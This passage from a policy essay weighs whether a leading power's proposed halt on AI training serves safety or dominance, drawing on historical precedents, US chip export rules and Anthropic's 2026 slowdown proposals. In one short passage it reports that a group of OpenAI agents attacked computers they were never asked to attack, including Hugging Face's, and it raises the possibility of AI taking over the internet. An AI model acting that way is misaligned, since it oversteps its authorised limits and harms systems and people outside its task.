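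Where equal terms failed, Britain treated strong and weak states differently. Parliament authorised the navy to search Portuguese ships without permission in 1839 and Brazilian ones in 1845. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships. But when the United States objected fiercely in 1841 to British checks on ships flying its flag, Britain backed down, and it did so again in 1858 over searches near Cuba. A foreign official could reasonably have concluded that British restraint depended on how strongly the other side could retaliate. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* concludes from the campaign against the slave trade that liberals should use force sparingly and rethink the alternatives, though it expects no easy solutions.

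The United States agreed to mutual search in 1862, 55 years after Britain banned its own slave trade. By then most of the slaveholding states had left the Union, so the change in American politics probably mattered more than any new trust in Britain. France had freed its colonial slaves in 1848, after a revolution at home. Britain's sacrifice helps historians judge its motive, but it persuaded few of the governments that had to decide at the time.

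Britain might have persuaded more of the French and Americans if it had also limited the naval power they feared. Giving up the slave trade showed that it was serious about slavery, but didn't address their worry about its navy. L could make the same mistake by cancelling all its large training runs without limiting its other powers. This would be strong evidence that it feared the technology, but L could still track chips and disrupt data centres in other countries. To reassure T about those powers, L would have to accept limits on how it uses them.

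## Who decides, who benefits and when the halt ends

L could limit its enforcement powers by letting other states decide when it may use them. T can judge such an offer without knowing L's motive. The text of the halt should show who finds a violation and orders the response, what halted states receive, and what ends the halt.

### Why approval from a mixed council is informative

Powerful states often ask an international body to approve a use of force that they could carry out alone. *Coercion Through IOs* (Thompson, 2006) argues that approval gives outsiders information they could not get from the state. The argument draws on research into committees of the US Congress. Other legislators learn more when a committee whose members have different interests backs a bill than when a committee of enthusiasts does, because the enthusiasts would have backed it anyway. A "coalition of the willing"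 is like the committee of enthusiasts. Approval by the UN Security Council is more informative because its 15 members have different interests, and a resolution needs nine votes and no veto from the five permanent members.

Foreign governments mainly want to know how far the coercing state intends to go. According to Thompson, a state that works through the UN Security Council gives them a credible signal that its aims are limited, because it accepts less freedom of action, long bargaining, delay and closer scrutiny. The public abroad knows less about the policy and relies on the council's verdict to judge it. In a poll in January 2003, two-thirds of Canadians said they would believe the UN over President George W. Bush if the two disagreed about Iraq's weapons.

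Thompson's main case is the war over Kuwait, which Iraq invaded in August 1990. The American and British navies could have enforced the UN trade embargo at once, but let ships through for weeks while the United States sought a resolution permitting "minimum" force. That term could have meant almost anything, and China, France and the Soviet Union insisted on narrower wording. The United States then waited until 29 November for permission to go to war, and accepted a French compromise that gave Iraq until 15 January to withdraw.

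The delay gave Iraq time to prepare, but it also reassured other governments. France's defence minister had warned of American "hegemonic temptations", and Arab leaders feared that the troops would stay. By November, almost every European and Arab member of the coalition would support an attack only if the council approved it. Nearly 40 countries eventually sent personnel, and foreign governments contributed $54 billion. President George H. W. Bush later wrote that occupying Iraq would have gone far beyond what the resolutions allowed, though he had other reasons to stop, including the burden of an occupation.

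The council could not restrain the United States indefinitely. In 2003 the Americans invaded Iraq without its approval. Thompson accepts that such bodies usually cannot hold a powerful state to its commitments. A vote in favour of L's halt would therefore give T some information about the halt as it stood that day, but would not guarantee L's behaviour two years later.

T can again use likelihood ratios to estimate how much evidence an approval provides. Suppose T begins with even odds that the halt is justified, meaning R's training run is dangerous and the terms go no further than the danger requires. The approval probabilities in the table are invented.

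| Who votes | Chance of approving a justified halt | Chance of approving an unjustified halt | T's confidence after approval | T's confidence after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L's allies | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
| States with mixed interests | 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |
| The same states, after L has bought some votes | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| The same states, if R has a veto and always uses it | 0% | 0% | No approval possible | 50% |

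L's allies rarely refuse, so their approval hardly changes T's opinion, but their refusal counts more against L than a refusal from the mixed council does. If R vetoes everything, T learns nothing from a refusal.

### Whose approval persuades the public

Grieco, Gelpi and colleagues (2011), in *Let's Get a Second Opinion*, used survey data and an experiment about an imaginary American intervention in East Timor to study how international approval affects Americans' support for war. An international institution's endorsement raised support among people who valued that institution and among people who had no confidence in the president. Those who distrusted the president used the endorsement as a second opinion, as T might if it distrusted L.

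The experiment cannot show whether the endorsement has to come from a mixed group, because it presented the backing of the Security Council and of NATO, the Western military alliance, as a single endorsement (Grieco, Matsumura and Tago, 2020, *Unpacking the Cues*). The same paper describes an earlier study of presidential approval during international disputes, which found that Security Council approval gave presidents a larger boost when it came from members that usually voted differently from the United States. That finding fits Thompson's argument.

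*Social Cues* (Chu, 2025) found a different pattern in surveys and experiments in the United States, Japan and Egypt. Once Americans knew that NATO had approved a humanitarian intervention, the Security Council's approval added little support, but NATO's approval raised support even when the council had already approved. Egyptians responded little to either body and more to the Arab League. Chu concludes that people follow the groups they identify with and are not mainly looking for neutral information.

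These findings concern what persuades people, which can differ from what should persuade a careful official. A public that follows its friends will repeat their mistakes. T's ministers may therefore need a mixed council to inform their decision and T's regional organisation to help them defend it to voters.

### Votes that L can buy and R can block

James Baker, the American secretary of state, spent much of November 1990 gathering votes for the war resolution by asking for other governments' views and offering concessions and side-payments. Yemen voted against it, and the United States then cut aid to Yemen. Some concessions, such as a narrower mandate or a later deadline, make a policy better, but a payment unrelated to the policy only changes the number of votes. Before relying on a vote, T should find out what L has given each state that supported the halt, or threatened to take from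 it.

The Security Council would probably be useless to L. If L and R were the United States and China, in either order, R could veto any resolution against itself. L might then cite the precedent of Kosovo, where NATO intervened in 1999 without the council's approval. According to Chu, much of the international community called that intervention illegal but legitimate, and several non-Western members of the council did not condemn it. But NATO consists of America's allies, so outsiders could infer less about American intentions from its approval than they could have from the council's.

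T could instead propose a council of nine states in which neither L nor R has a vote. If a response needs six votes, L must win over six members to approve it, and R must win over four to block it. If it needs eight, L must win over eight and R only two. L might accept a higher threshold for bombing a data centre than for cutting off its chips, because nobody can undo a bombing.

The council would also have to act quickly, since R could finish a forbidden run in six months, and nearly four months passed between the invasion of Kuwait and permission to go to war. A rule in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues could help. It would let the head of the treaty's technical body change the training limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it. L could similarly be allowed to cut a data centre's power for 30 days on its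 own judgement, but would then have to restore it unless the nine-member council agreed with the cut.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, the only state with atomic bombs, had about nine of them and offered to give up its monopoly. That March, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, written by American officials and scientists, had proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear activity itself. No state, including the United States, would have kept such a programme of its own.

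Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's chosen representative, presented a revised version to the UN's Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. He added punishments for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working, and he set no date for that.

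The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later by proposing the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all of them within three months of the ban taking effect. They would work out the controls separately, and the veto would remain.

Either order of steps would have left one side exposed. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and factories to foreigners while the United States still had its bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have had to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building its own, as it was trying to do.

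The dispute over the veto was just as hard to settle. A veto would have let either power break the agreement and block its own punishment. But if a majority decided instead, Poland was the only other member of the commission that usually voted with the Soviet Union. Baruch's rule applied equally to both powers, but the Americans had far less to fear from a vote. On 30 December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet consent, and it never took effect. In 1948 the Soviet Union suggested introducing the ban and the controls together, but the two sides still disagreed about what the controls should be. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

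Researchers still draw different lessons from the American offer, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, describes two of them. Zaidi and Dafoe see a rare moment when influential people genuinely considered giving up a monopoly. In their account, the plan lost support because of growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The United States would have kept its bombs for an unspecified time and its knowledge of how to build them permanently. It also tested two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, during the negotiations.

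Both accounts could be right, because sincere scientists may have designed a plan that the government then presented on terms that suited it. But the offer alone is weak evidence of sincerity, since a government gives up nothing by making a generous offer that the other side is sure to refuse. The Soviet Union also gave up nothing by offering to destroy bombs, because it had none. If L makes R an offer, T should ask what L would lose if R accepted.

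T could also suggest a better sequence, in which both states stop their training runs on the same day. Either can start again if the other cheats, so L does not need a complete inspection system before it stops. Slower steps, such as registering chips, could follow in small matched stages, each with a date, so that neither state would have to give up much before seeing the other do the same.

### Four arrangements proposed for AI

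In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the council of the United States and China could act only if both agreed, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions. The council would also appoint the technical body's head, whom it could dismiss, and fund the body's regular budget. Under this arrangement, neither L nor R could judge the other alone, which removes much of the conflict of interest between them.

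It does not address the interest the two would share in keeping other states behind. They could agree to approve each other's special cases while refusing T's. The draft also presumes that any unauthorised training run above the limits is an attempt to create superintelligence, so T could not defend a run as harmless. Other states could join a debate if the council invited them, but could not vote. Scher and colleagues defend this as reflecting where power lies, and allow the council to add members. T could ask that some of the new seats go to states with no frontier projects.

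Even the two-power version may be hard to reach. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues think the NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. They doubt that the major powers will make a similar agreement on AI until those powers share an idea of what a stable balance would look like.

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, consider returning to the 1946 idea of an international monopoly on dangerous development. They expect it to need less intrusive monitoring than limits on national projects would, though it might weaken national sovereignty. No government would have its own frontier project to protect, which would remove the conflict of interest that L has in the worked case.

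But the monopoly's managers would have a reason to find their own work safe, and L would probably supply many of the staff. The state hosting the monopoly's computers might also seize them. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed spreading its authority's plants among several countries to reduce this risk, and T could ask for the same with data centres. It is far from certain that states would agree to any of this. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute, and they think it is too early to say which arrangement is most feasible.

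Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes rewarding states that accept oversight with access to advanced chips. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, a state could import these chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. If the agency were independent of the leading AI power, that power could no longer decide alone which states should get chips.

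A threat to withhold imports has little force against a state that makes the chips or controls the companies that do. Belfield notes that many steps in the chip supply chain depend on one to three companies, whereas each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has between six and 59 manufacturers. The chip-making states would therefore have to accept some other penalty for their own violations. Belfield also suggests that a joint project led by the United States could conduct the largest training runs, and leaves agreements with adversaries until the project's last phase. Under those terms, L's side would run the frontier project while R waited for permission to buy chips.

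Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, rely on deterrence instead of a council. They expect rival powers to deter any bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and believe it already describes the AI superpowers' position. L could not simply exempt itself, because R could disrupt L's projects too.

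This restrains L but removes no one's conflict of interest, since L and R would each judge the other. R could exaggerate the danger of L's work as easily as L could exaggerate R's, and a strike based on a mistake could start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues propose to reduce that risk by making data centres more transparent, building them far from cities and agreeing in advance how a confrontation would escalate. The restraint on L would also disappear if the halt left R too weak to carry out its threat. T would have no say and probably no means of sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues would also deny chips to terrorists and "small pariah states", so T should ask who would decide which states those were.

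### What the halted states receive

Hatz warns that a club of technologically advanced states could leave the rest of the world further behind. Chips for Peace, one proposal in the review, aims to prevent this by having members regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and limit what they supply to non-members. Scher and colleagues suggest offering members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Belfield wants the agency that inspects states to also promote research and access.

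The value of these benefits to R depends partly on who can take them away. Suppose access to L's models is worth 100 a year to R, so five years of reliable access is worth 500. If there is a 20% chance at the start of each year that L will cut R off for good, the expected value falls to about 269. This risk reduces the offer's value to R by nearly half, even if L never cuts R off.

L could make the offer more reliable without making it larger. For example, it could let R keep a stock of inspected chips on R's own territory, which R could go on using for permitted work if L withdrew its models. L could also give R copies of some models, but only those that would still be safe if R modified them. In either case, L should owe the benefits to every state that keeps to the limit, however it votes on other matters. Otherwise L could trade the benefits for votes on the council.

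If L refused to share harmless uses of AI, such as flood forecasting or reading medical scans, that would also be evidence that it wants more than safety. L might charge for its models for ordinary commercial reasons, but those would not explain refusing to sell them at a price others pay.

### When the halt ends

Scher and colleagues want their halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. They suggest several conditions for lifting it, including years of success in safety research, wide agreement that the methods work, and a globally monitored project to continue development. Political leaders might add others, such as a solution to mass unemployment. Each addition could lengthen the halt, and some would have little to do with whether R's next training run was safe. T should therefore ask that the list be completed before the halt begins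 and changed only by a vote of the council.

Somebody also has to declare that the conditions have been met. If L alone can do this, it can keep its rivals halted by asking for more evidence. A two-power council may be no better, because if both members must agree to lift the halt, either can prolong it by refusing.

The UN's sanctions on Libya show how a measure with no end date can outlast support for it. The Security Council imposed them in 1992 to make Libya hand over two men suspected of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. The United States and Britain could veto any resolution to lift them. Hurd explains in *The Strategic Use of Liberal Internationalism* that both sides appealed to the same principles, including due process and respect for international organisations.

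In June 1998 African governments announced that they would stop obeying the sanctions on Libya that September unless the United States and Britain accepted a trial in a neutral country. Two months later, the two powers agreed to a Scottish court sitting in the Netherlands. Libya surrendered the suspects in April 1999, and the council suspended the sanctions that month and formally lifted them in 2003. Although the two powers also faced other pressure, the announcement shows that third states can bargain over the end of a measure by jointly threatening to withdraw their cooperation.

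T can compare rules for ending the halt by asking what happens if nobody can agree.

| Rule | If nobody can agree | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The halt expires on a fixed date | It ends | R resumes while its work is still dangerous |
| The council reviews the halt, which continues unless members vote to end it | It continues | L's supporters keep it going after the danger has passed |
| The council reviews the halt, which ends unless members vote to renew it | It ends | R's supporters end it too early |
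| L declares when the conditions are met | It continues | L never declares them met |

With a fixed end date, R knows how long it must wait and L cannot extend the halt by itself. But nobody can know at the start how long safety research will take, and R could spend the wait building data centres to use when the limit ends.

Review dates let the council use what it has learned, but their effect depends on whether members must vote to end the halt or to renew it. Suppose a decision requires six of nine votes and L can always rely on four members. If the halt continues until members vote to end it, those four can keep it in force indefinitely. If it lapses unless members vote to renew it, L has to persuade at least two others each time, which gives it a reason to keep its promises.

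Frequent renewal votes are risky if the danger is real. If each vote has a 10% chance of ending a halt that is still needed, five annual votes have a 41% chance of doing so. Voting only after the second and fourth years would reduce the chance to 19%, but would check L less often. T should prefer frequent votes if it mainly fears L's dominance, and less frequent ones if it mainly fears R's project.

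A failed vote would do less damage if the halt ended in stages. L's authority to disrupt data centres could end at once, while inspections continued and the training limit doubled every six months. R could resume its work without an immediate race, and the council would have time to restore the limit if new evidence of danger appeared. The same limit should apply to L throughout, or L could use the transition to increase its lead.

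The agreement should also cover what L has built to enforce the halt. L could transfer its chip-tracking system to an international body and delete its records of R's data centres. T could check that the transfer had taken place, but not whether L had kept a copy.

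## Applying the tests to American policy and the 2026 slowdown dispute

The closest real case to L's halt is the American effort to keep advanced AI chips out of China. It is milder because the United States has not limited what China may train or threatened to disrupt a training run. American governments have also justified the controls mainly on grounds of national security, and do not usually claim to judge on anyone else's behalf.

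The argument that AI endangers everyone has come more from American companies, especially Anthropic, than from the government. In September 2026 Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and for the chip controls to stay. L's position is therefore split between the government, which does the enforcing, and a company with a commercial stake, which argues that the danger is shared. T's officials have to test the two separately, because Anthropic's sincerity would not make the government's policy a safety measure.

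### "As large of a lead as possible"

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States had previously been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced chips and the machines that make them. The department gave narrower reasons, saying that China could use the chips to modernise its armed forces, develop weapons of mass destruction and abuse human rights.

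A government could have both aims, since a large lead may be the best protection against a rival's army. But they justify different policies. The Commerce Department's reasons would allow sales to a Chinese hospital if someone could check that the chips stayed there. Sullivan's aim is a reason to refuse the hospital too, because any growth in China's computing power narrows the lead, and it sets no point at which the lead would be large enough. His speech is the clearest official evidence for the dominance reading, but it dates from 2022, when few governments were discussing loss of control of AI.

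Safety ideas did play some part. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the controls partly to "compute governance", or governing AI through the computing power it needs. The controls have left Chinese companies, particularly start-ups, with far less computing power than their American competitors. But Brookings finds that Chinese laboratories responded by making their models more efficient. If those methods spread, everyone will need fewer chips to build a dangerous model, and a later limit on the size of training runs will offer less protection.

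### Chips for a share of the revenue

The Trump administration began to allow some chip sales to China that its predecessor had blocked, in return for a share of the revenue. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain weaker chips sold to China. In December Trump said that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, if the government received 25%. In January 2026 a Commerce Department rule ended the presumption that officials would refuse licences for such chips and had them review each application case by case. The rule required an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips, and it limited an exporter's shipments of a chip to China to half the volume that it supplied to American customers.

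If the chips could help cause a global catastrophe, the government's taking a quarter of the price would not make them safer. The volume cap is also hard to explain as a safety measure. It lets China buy more whenever Americans buy more, so it limits China's share but not the total computing power available for dangerous work.

The H200 sales don't fit a simple bid for dominance either, because a government that wanted the largest possible lead would not have made them. Officials argued that Chinese developers who used American chips would remain dependent on them, which could be a subtler way to dominate. Revenue and better trade relations are simpler explanations for the sales.

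Trump's remarks in November 2026 are more revealing. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, he suggested that China could buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. Since a chip is just as dangerous after Nvidia makes a faster one, the condition makes more sense if the aim is to keep China a step behind, which is close to the policy that Sullivan said the United States had abandoned. Asked about disagreements in his administration over how hard to press Beijing, Trump also said he did not want to "insult China" just before a visit. A leader who feared an imminent catastrophe would probably not have let concern about giving offense affect the timing.

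Any third state that supported the controls in 2022 has since seen the purpose of those controls change at least once. T should expect L's purpose to change too, particularly after an election.

### A rule that reaches third states

Chinese companies had been getting round the controls by renting chips in other countries' data centres. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department released a rule to stop this. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know a data centre anywhere will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or another restricted country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 H100s.

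At half their top speed, 750 H100s would take a month to reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose for everyone. They would take more than 40 years to repeat the hypothetical L's largest training run. A Chinese company could apparently rent that many chips in each of several data centres if the centres were not linked. Still, the threshold is low, and no American company faces one like it.

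The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the department sees a high risk that they will end up in Chinese hands. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter or other supplier files reports. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore get chips without the licence that its Malaysian competitor needs. The department may exempt American companies because it finds them easier to check. It could test that explanation by offering the same exemption to any Malaysian company that passed the same checks.

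Other states have very little say in this. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. The rule took effect on 19 November, and the department will accept comments until 19 January. Under the rule, a foreign data centre may also need American permission to start serving Chinese customers with chips it has already installed, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The United States says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may restrict imports from them.

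Singapore's case is a warning to T. Singapore has joined the United States in a declaration on AI supply chains, but its companies still need licences. Its support may have earned it something in private, but not an exemption from the rule. In the department's favour, this suggests that it did not exempt every friendly government. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that chip designers based in Israel, a close American ally, can't qualify for one of the rule's easier routes.

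Some features of the rule suggest a limited purpose. Chinese companies can still rent smaller amounts of computing power, and the licence requirement for data centres does not cover commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what shoppers see. A government that wanted to hold China back everywhere would have had no reason to make these exceptions. However, the stated purpose is to stop foreign actors from using American computing technology to threaten "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", with no mention of a danger to anyone else.

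The rule also formally ended an unenforced Biden-era control on exporting the weights of advanced models. A leading power worried mainly about dangerous AI would have had at least as much reason to control the models as the chips.

### The suspension of Anthropic's best models

The chip controls do not limit what American laboratories build at home. The government came closest to restraining one of them on 12 June 2026. According to the company statement in Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*, the government ordered Anthropic to block access to its two most capable models by "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers and called the order a misunderstanding. An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according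 to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

Anthropic said the government was worried that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards to use it for certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding flaws in software. The company thought the problem was narrow, and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. The department had lifted the order by 1 July. Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026) reports that the department never explained the order, which followed a Pentagon decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. The government may therefore have had other reasons for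 acting against the company.

The order damaged customers' goodwill toward Anthropic, but it is weak evidence that the United States restrains its own AI projects. It stopped no training, and it would have left every American free to use both models. An American criminal could have used the same trick to get round the safeguards. The order may have taken this form because export controls were the quickest legal power available, and those controls deal with foreigners. The order did show that the government can act within hours.

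T can learn more from the order about the benefits it might receive from L. Foreign governments and companies that relied on the two models lost access on a Friday evening, whether or not their countries were friendly to the United States, and waited almost three weeks to get it back. If L offers T or R access to its models in return for accepting the halt, they should expect this kind of interruption.

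### The accord and the president's refusal

On 29 September Trump and six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so signing it reveals little.

Trump has refused to slow AI down. WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that he dismissed calls for government action as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that at the November summit in Shenzhen he called AI "almost completely good" but accepted that it had some bad elements to manage. House Speaker Mike Johnson also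 ruled out a moratorium and said that AI companies could regulate themselves.

Trump's position is at least consistent. L tells R that large training runs are too dangerous to allow but may continue its own, whereas Trump opposes international limits on the technology in principle and restricts China's access to chips because he wants the United States to lead. A third state could support him because it prefers an American lead to a Chinese one, but it would have little reason to believe it was helping to prevent a catastrophe.

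### Amodei's call to slow down

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) makes the safety argument that the government does not, and gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second is that a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own, had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over the entire internet.

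Amodei proposes three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators access like that of its employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to check compliance. The steps need not happen in strict order. He says that pacing "does not mean halting", and hopes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities would greatly reduce the risk.

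He also promises that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice companies' commercial advantage or the American lead. To protect that lead, he would keep restricting sales to China of the most advanced chips and the equipment to make them. A Chinese lead, he warns, would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". Under this plan, American companies would slow down together, so none would lose ground to another, and China would have to slow down without getting the chips it wants. Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute in New York, asks what cooperation on safety would look like for Beijing if the United States kept restricting China's computing power.

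If the roles were reversed, and a Chinese company proposed that both countries slow down while China kept its lead and denied the United States advanced chips, Washington would almost certainly call it containment. Amodei could reply that the two governments are not alike, and that he fears what an authoritarian one would do with a lead. That is a serious reason to prefer an American lead, but it concerns who should hold power and doesn't address whether anyone can control the technology.

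### Beijing's answer

Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance. The state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China. An editorial in China Daily, also state-owned, treated support for Amodei from Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman as a coordinated attempt to preserve American dominance. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* quotes the editorial's comparison to a club "whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced".

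The complaint about the chip controls is accurate, since Amodei asks for them openly. The complaint about exclusion is only half right. His second step leaves China out, but he writes that the third, pacing the whole world, would require Chinese cooperation.

The Global Times article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes experts who think the American companies that want to slow down and the officials who refuse to are all trying to preserve American dominance. This theory is very hard to disprove because both a call for restraint and a refusal of restraint would fit it, so neither can count as evidence for it.

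One of the experts, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, does make a testable prediction. He says no company will really slow down, because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". Anthropic tested that prediction ten weeks later.

### What Anthropic has bound itself to

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposed a law and described the steps Anthropic had already taken. The law would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside the companies. It would make companies wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and let the authorities block models that failed to meet safety standards suited to their abilities. Anthropic could lose a good deal under such a law, because officials could stop it from training a model, using it internally or selling it.

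In the main voluntary step, Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November to January 2027. It wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve alignment, meaning how well the model follows its makers' intentions. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

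The delay is evidence against Ma's prediction, and a company that cared only about its lead would have been less likely to delay. But the delay is short compared with the lead over China, which is six to nine months. Even if each week of delay set Anthropic back a week, six weeks would use up about 15% to 23% of that lead. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that smaller-scale research and development continued.

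Anthropic would also have had a commercial reason to tighten security first, since a stolen model would be a disaster for the company as well as a danger to others. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that Anthropic's checks had found more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety, security and related work and is moving over 100 more. Those transfers are harder to explain as self-protection alone, because many of the staff came from the teams that make its models more capable.

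The second step is a trial waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research to improve the next generation. It may use the model for safety and security work during that time if the model passes internal safety checks. The proposed law would require a wait of around 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long. Amodei can fairly say that waiting is a greater disadvantage when competitors do not have to wait. But T might remember the difference if L ever asks R to accept a limit that L itself applies in a milder form.

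Anthropic has also let six researchers from METR work inside the company since mid-October. This is the only step that lets outsiders observe the other steps directly. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, welcomes the arrangement but says the laboratories are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. METR is American, so R would probably not accept its word alone.

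Part 2 appeared less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. In September Karpf had noted that the company was already winning the AI race and telling investors it could address a market worth $30 trillion. A reputation for caution helps sell AI to banks and governments. Anthropic's security measures also worked as advertising for its product. When Amodei wrote that the company was replacing outside software with its own, partly by using its model Claude, the share prices of Salesforce, Adobe and other software companies fell.

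The company's support for chip controls also predates the current alarm. In written testimony to Congress, Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that without strong controls, AI data centre construction could move abroad and threaten the United States' "strategic advantage". In Part 2, Amodei again wants to keep the controls firmly in place, and he backs three bills on chips. Anthropic's restraint is therefore fairly good evidence that it fears the technology. But that restraint does not reassure China about American power, just as Britain's sacrifice of its slave trade did not reassure France about the Royal Navy.

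Some critics want Amodei to go much further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who, with Senator Bernie Sanders, has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Amodei objects that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes safe development is possible. His first objection would no longer apply if everyone stopped, so Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. L's leaders could answer the same question without weakening their security, and T could infer from a refusal that fear of R was not their only reason to continue.

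### China under the same tests

China has not halted anyone's AI and doesn't control the supply of advanced chips, so there is little evidence of what it would do with a lead. Both countries' current proposals suit their positions, with China behind and the United States ahead.

Xi has urged countries to use open-source AI, offered to help developing nations and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". He has also proposed an open-source community for BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. When Chinese companies let anyone download their models, they make it harder for American companies to charge high prices for theirs. T benefits too, and more securely than from a subscription, because nobody can withdraw a model that T has already downloaded. But open release also spreads any dangerous abilities to everyone. China's openness would become evidence of commitment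 if its companies took the lead and still gave away their best models.

In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. An international body could give third states a voice they lack under American chip rules. It could also give its host more influence over the staff and the agenda. T should judge it by its voting rules and by whether it could inspect a laboratory in China.

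The two governments' experts disagree less about the danger itself than the September exchange suggested. On 14 September, the day of Guo's remarks about fearmongering, a Chinese standards body published an updated safety framework, drafted with guidance from the cyberspace regulator. The body warned that AI was tending towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, and that its speed and direction might exceed human control. Amodei's first reason for slowing down was the same danger, so China can hardly treat it as an American invention.

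The framework shows that Chinese officials take the risk seriously. Stopping a Chinese company from training or using a model would be better evidence of restraint, but the framework is not publicly known to have done so. The Chinese government also has a secondary interest. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned in September that AI in hostile hands could threaten China's "political, institutional, and ideological security". A government that counts criticism of its ideology as a safety problem could use a halt to suppress much more than dangerous training runs.

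### What the two governments have agreed

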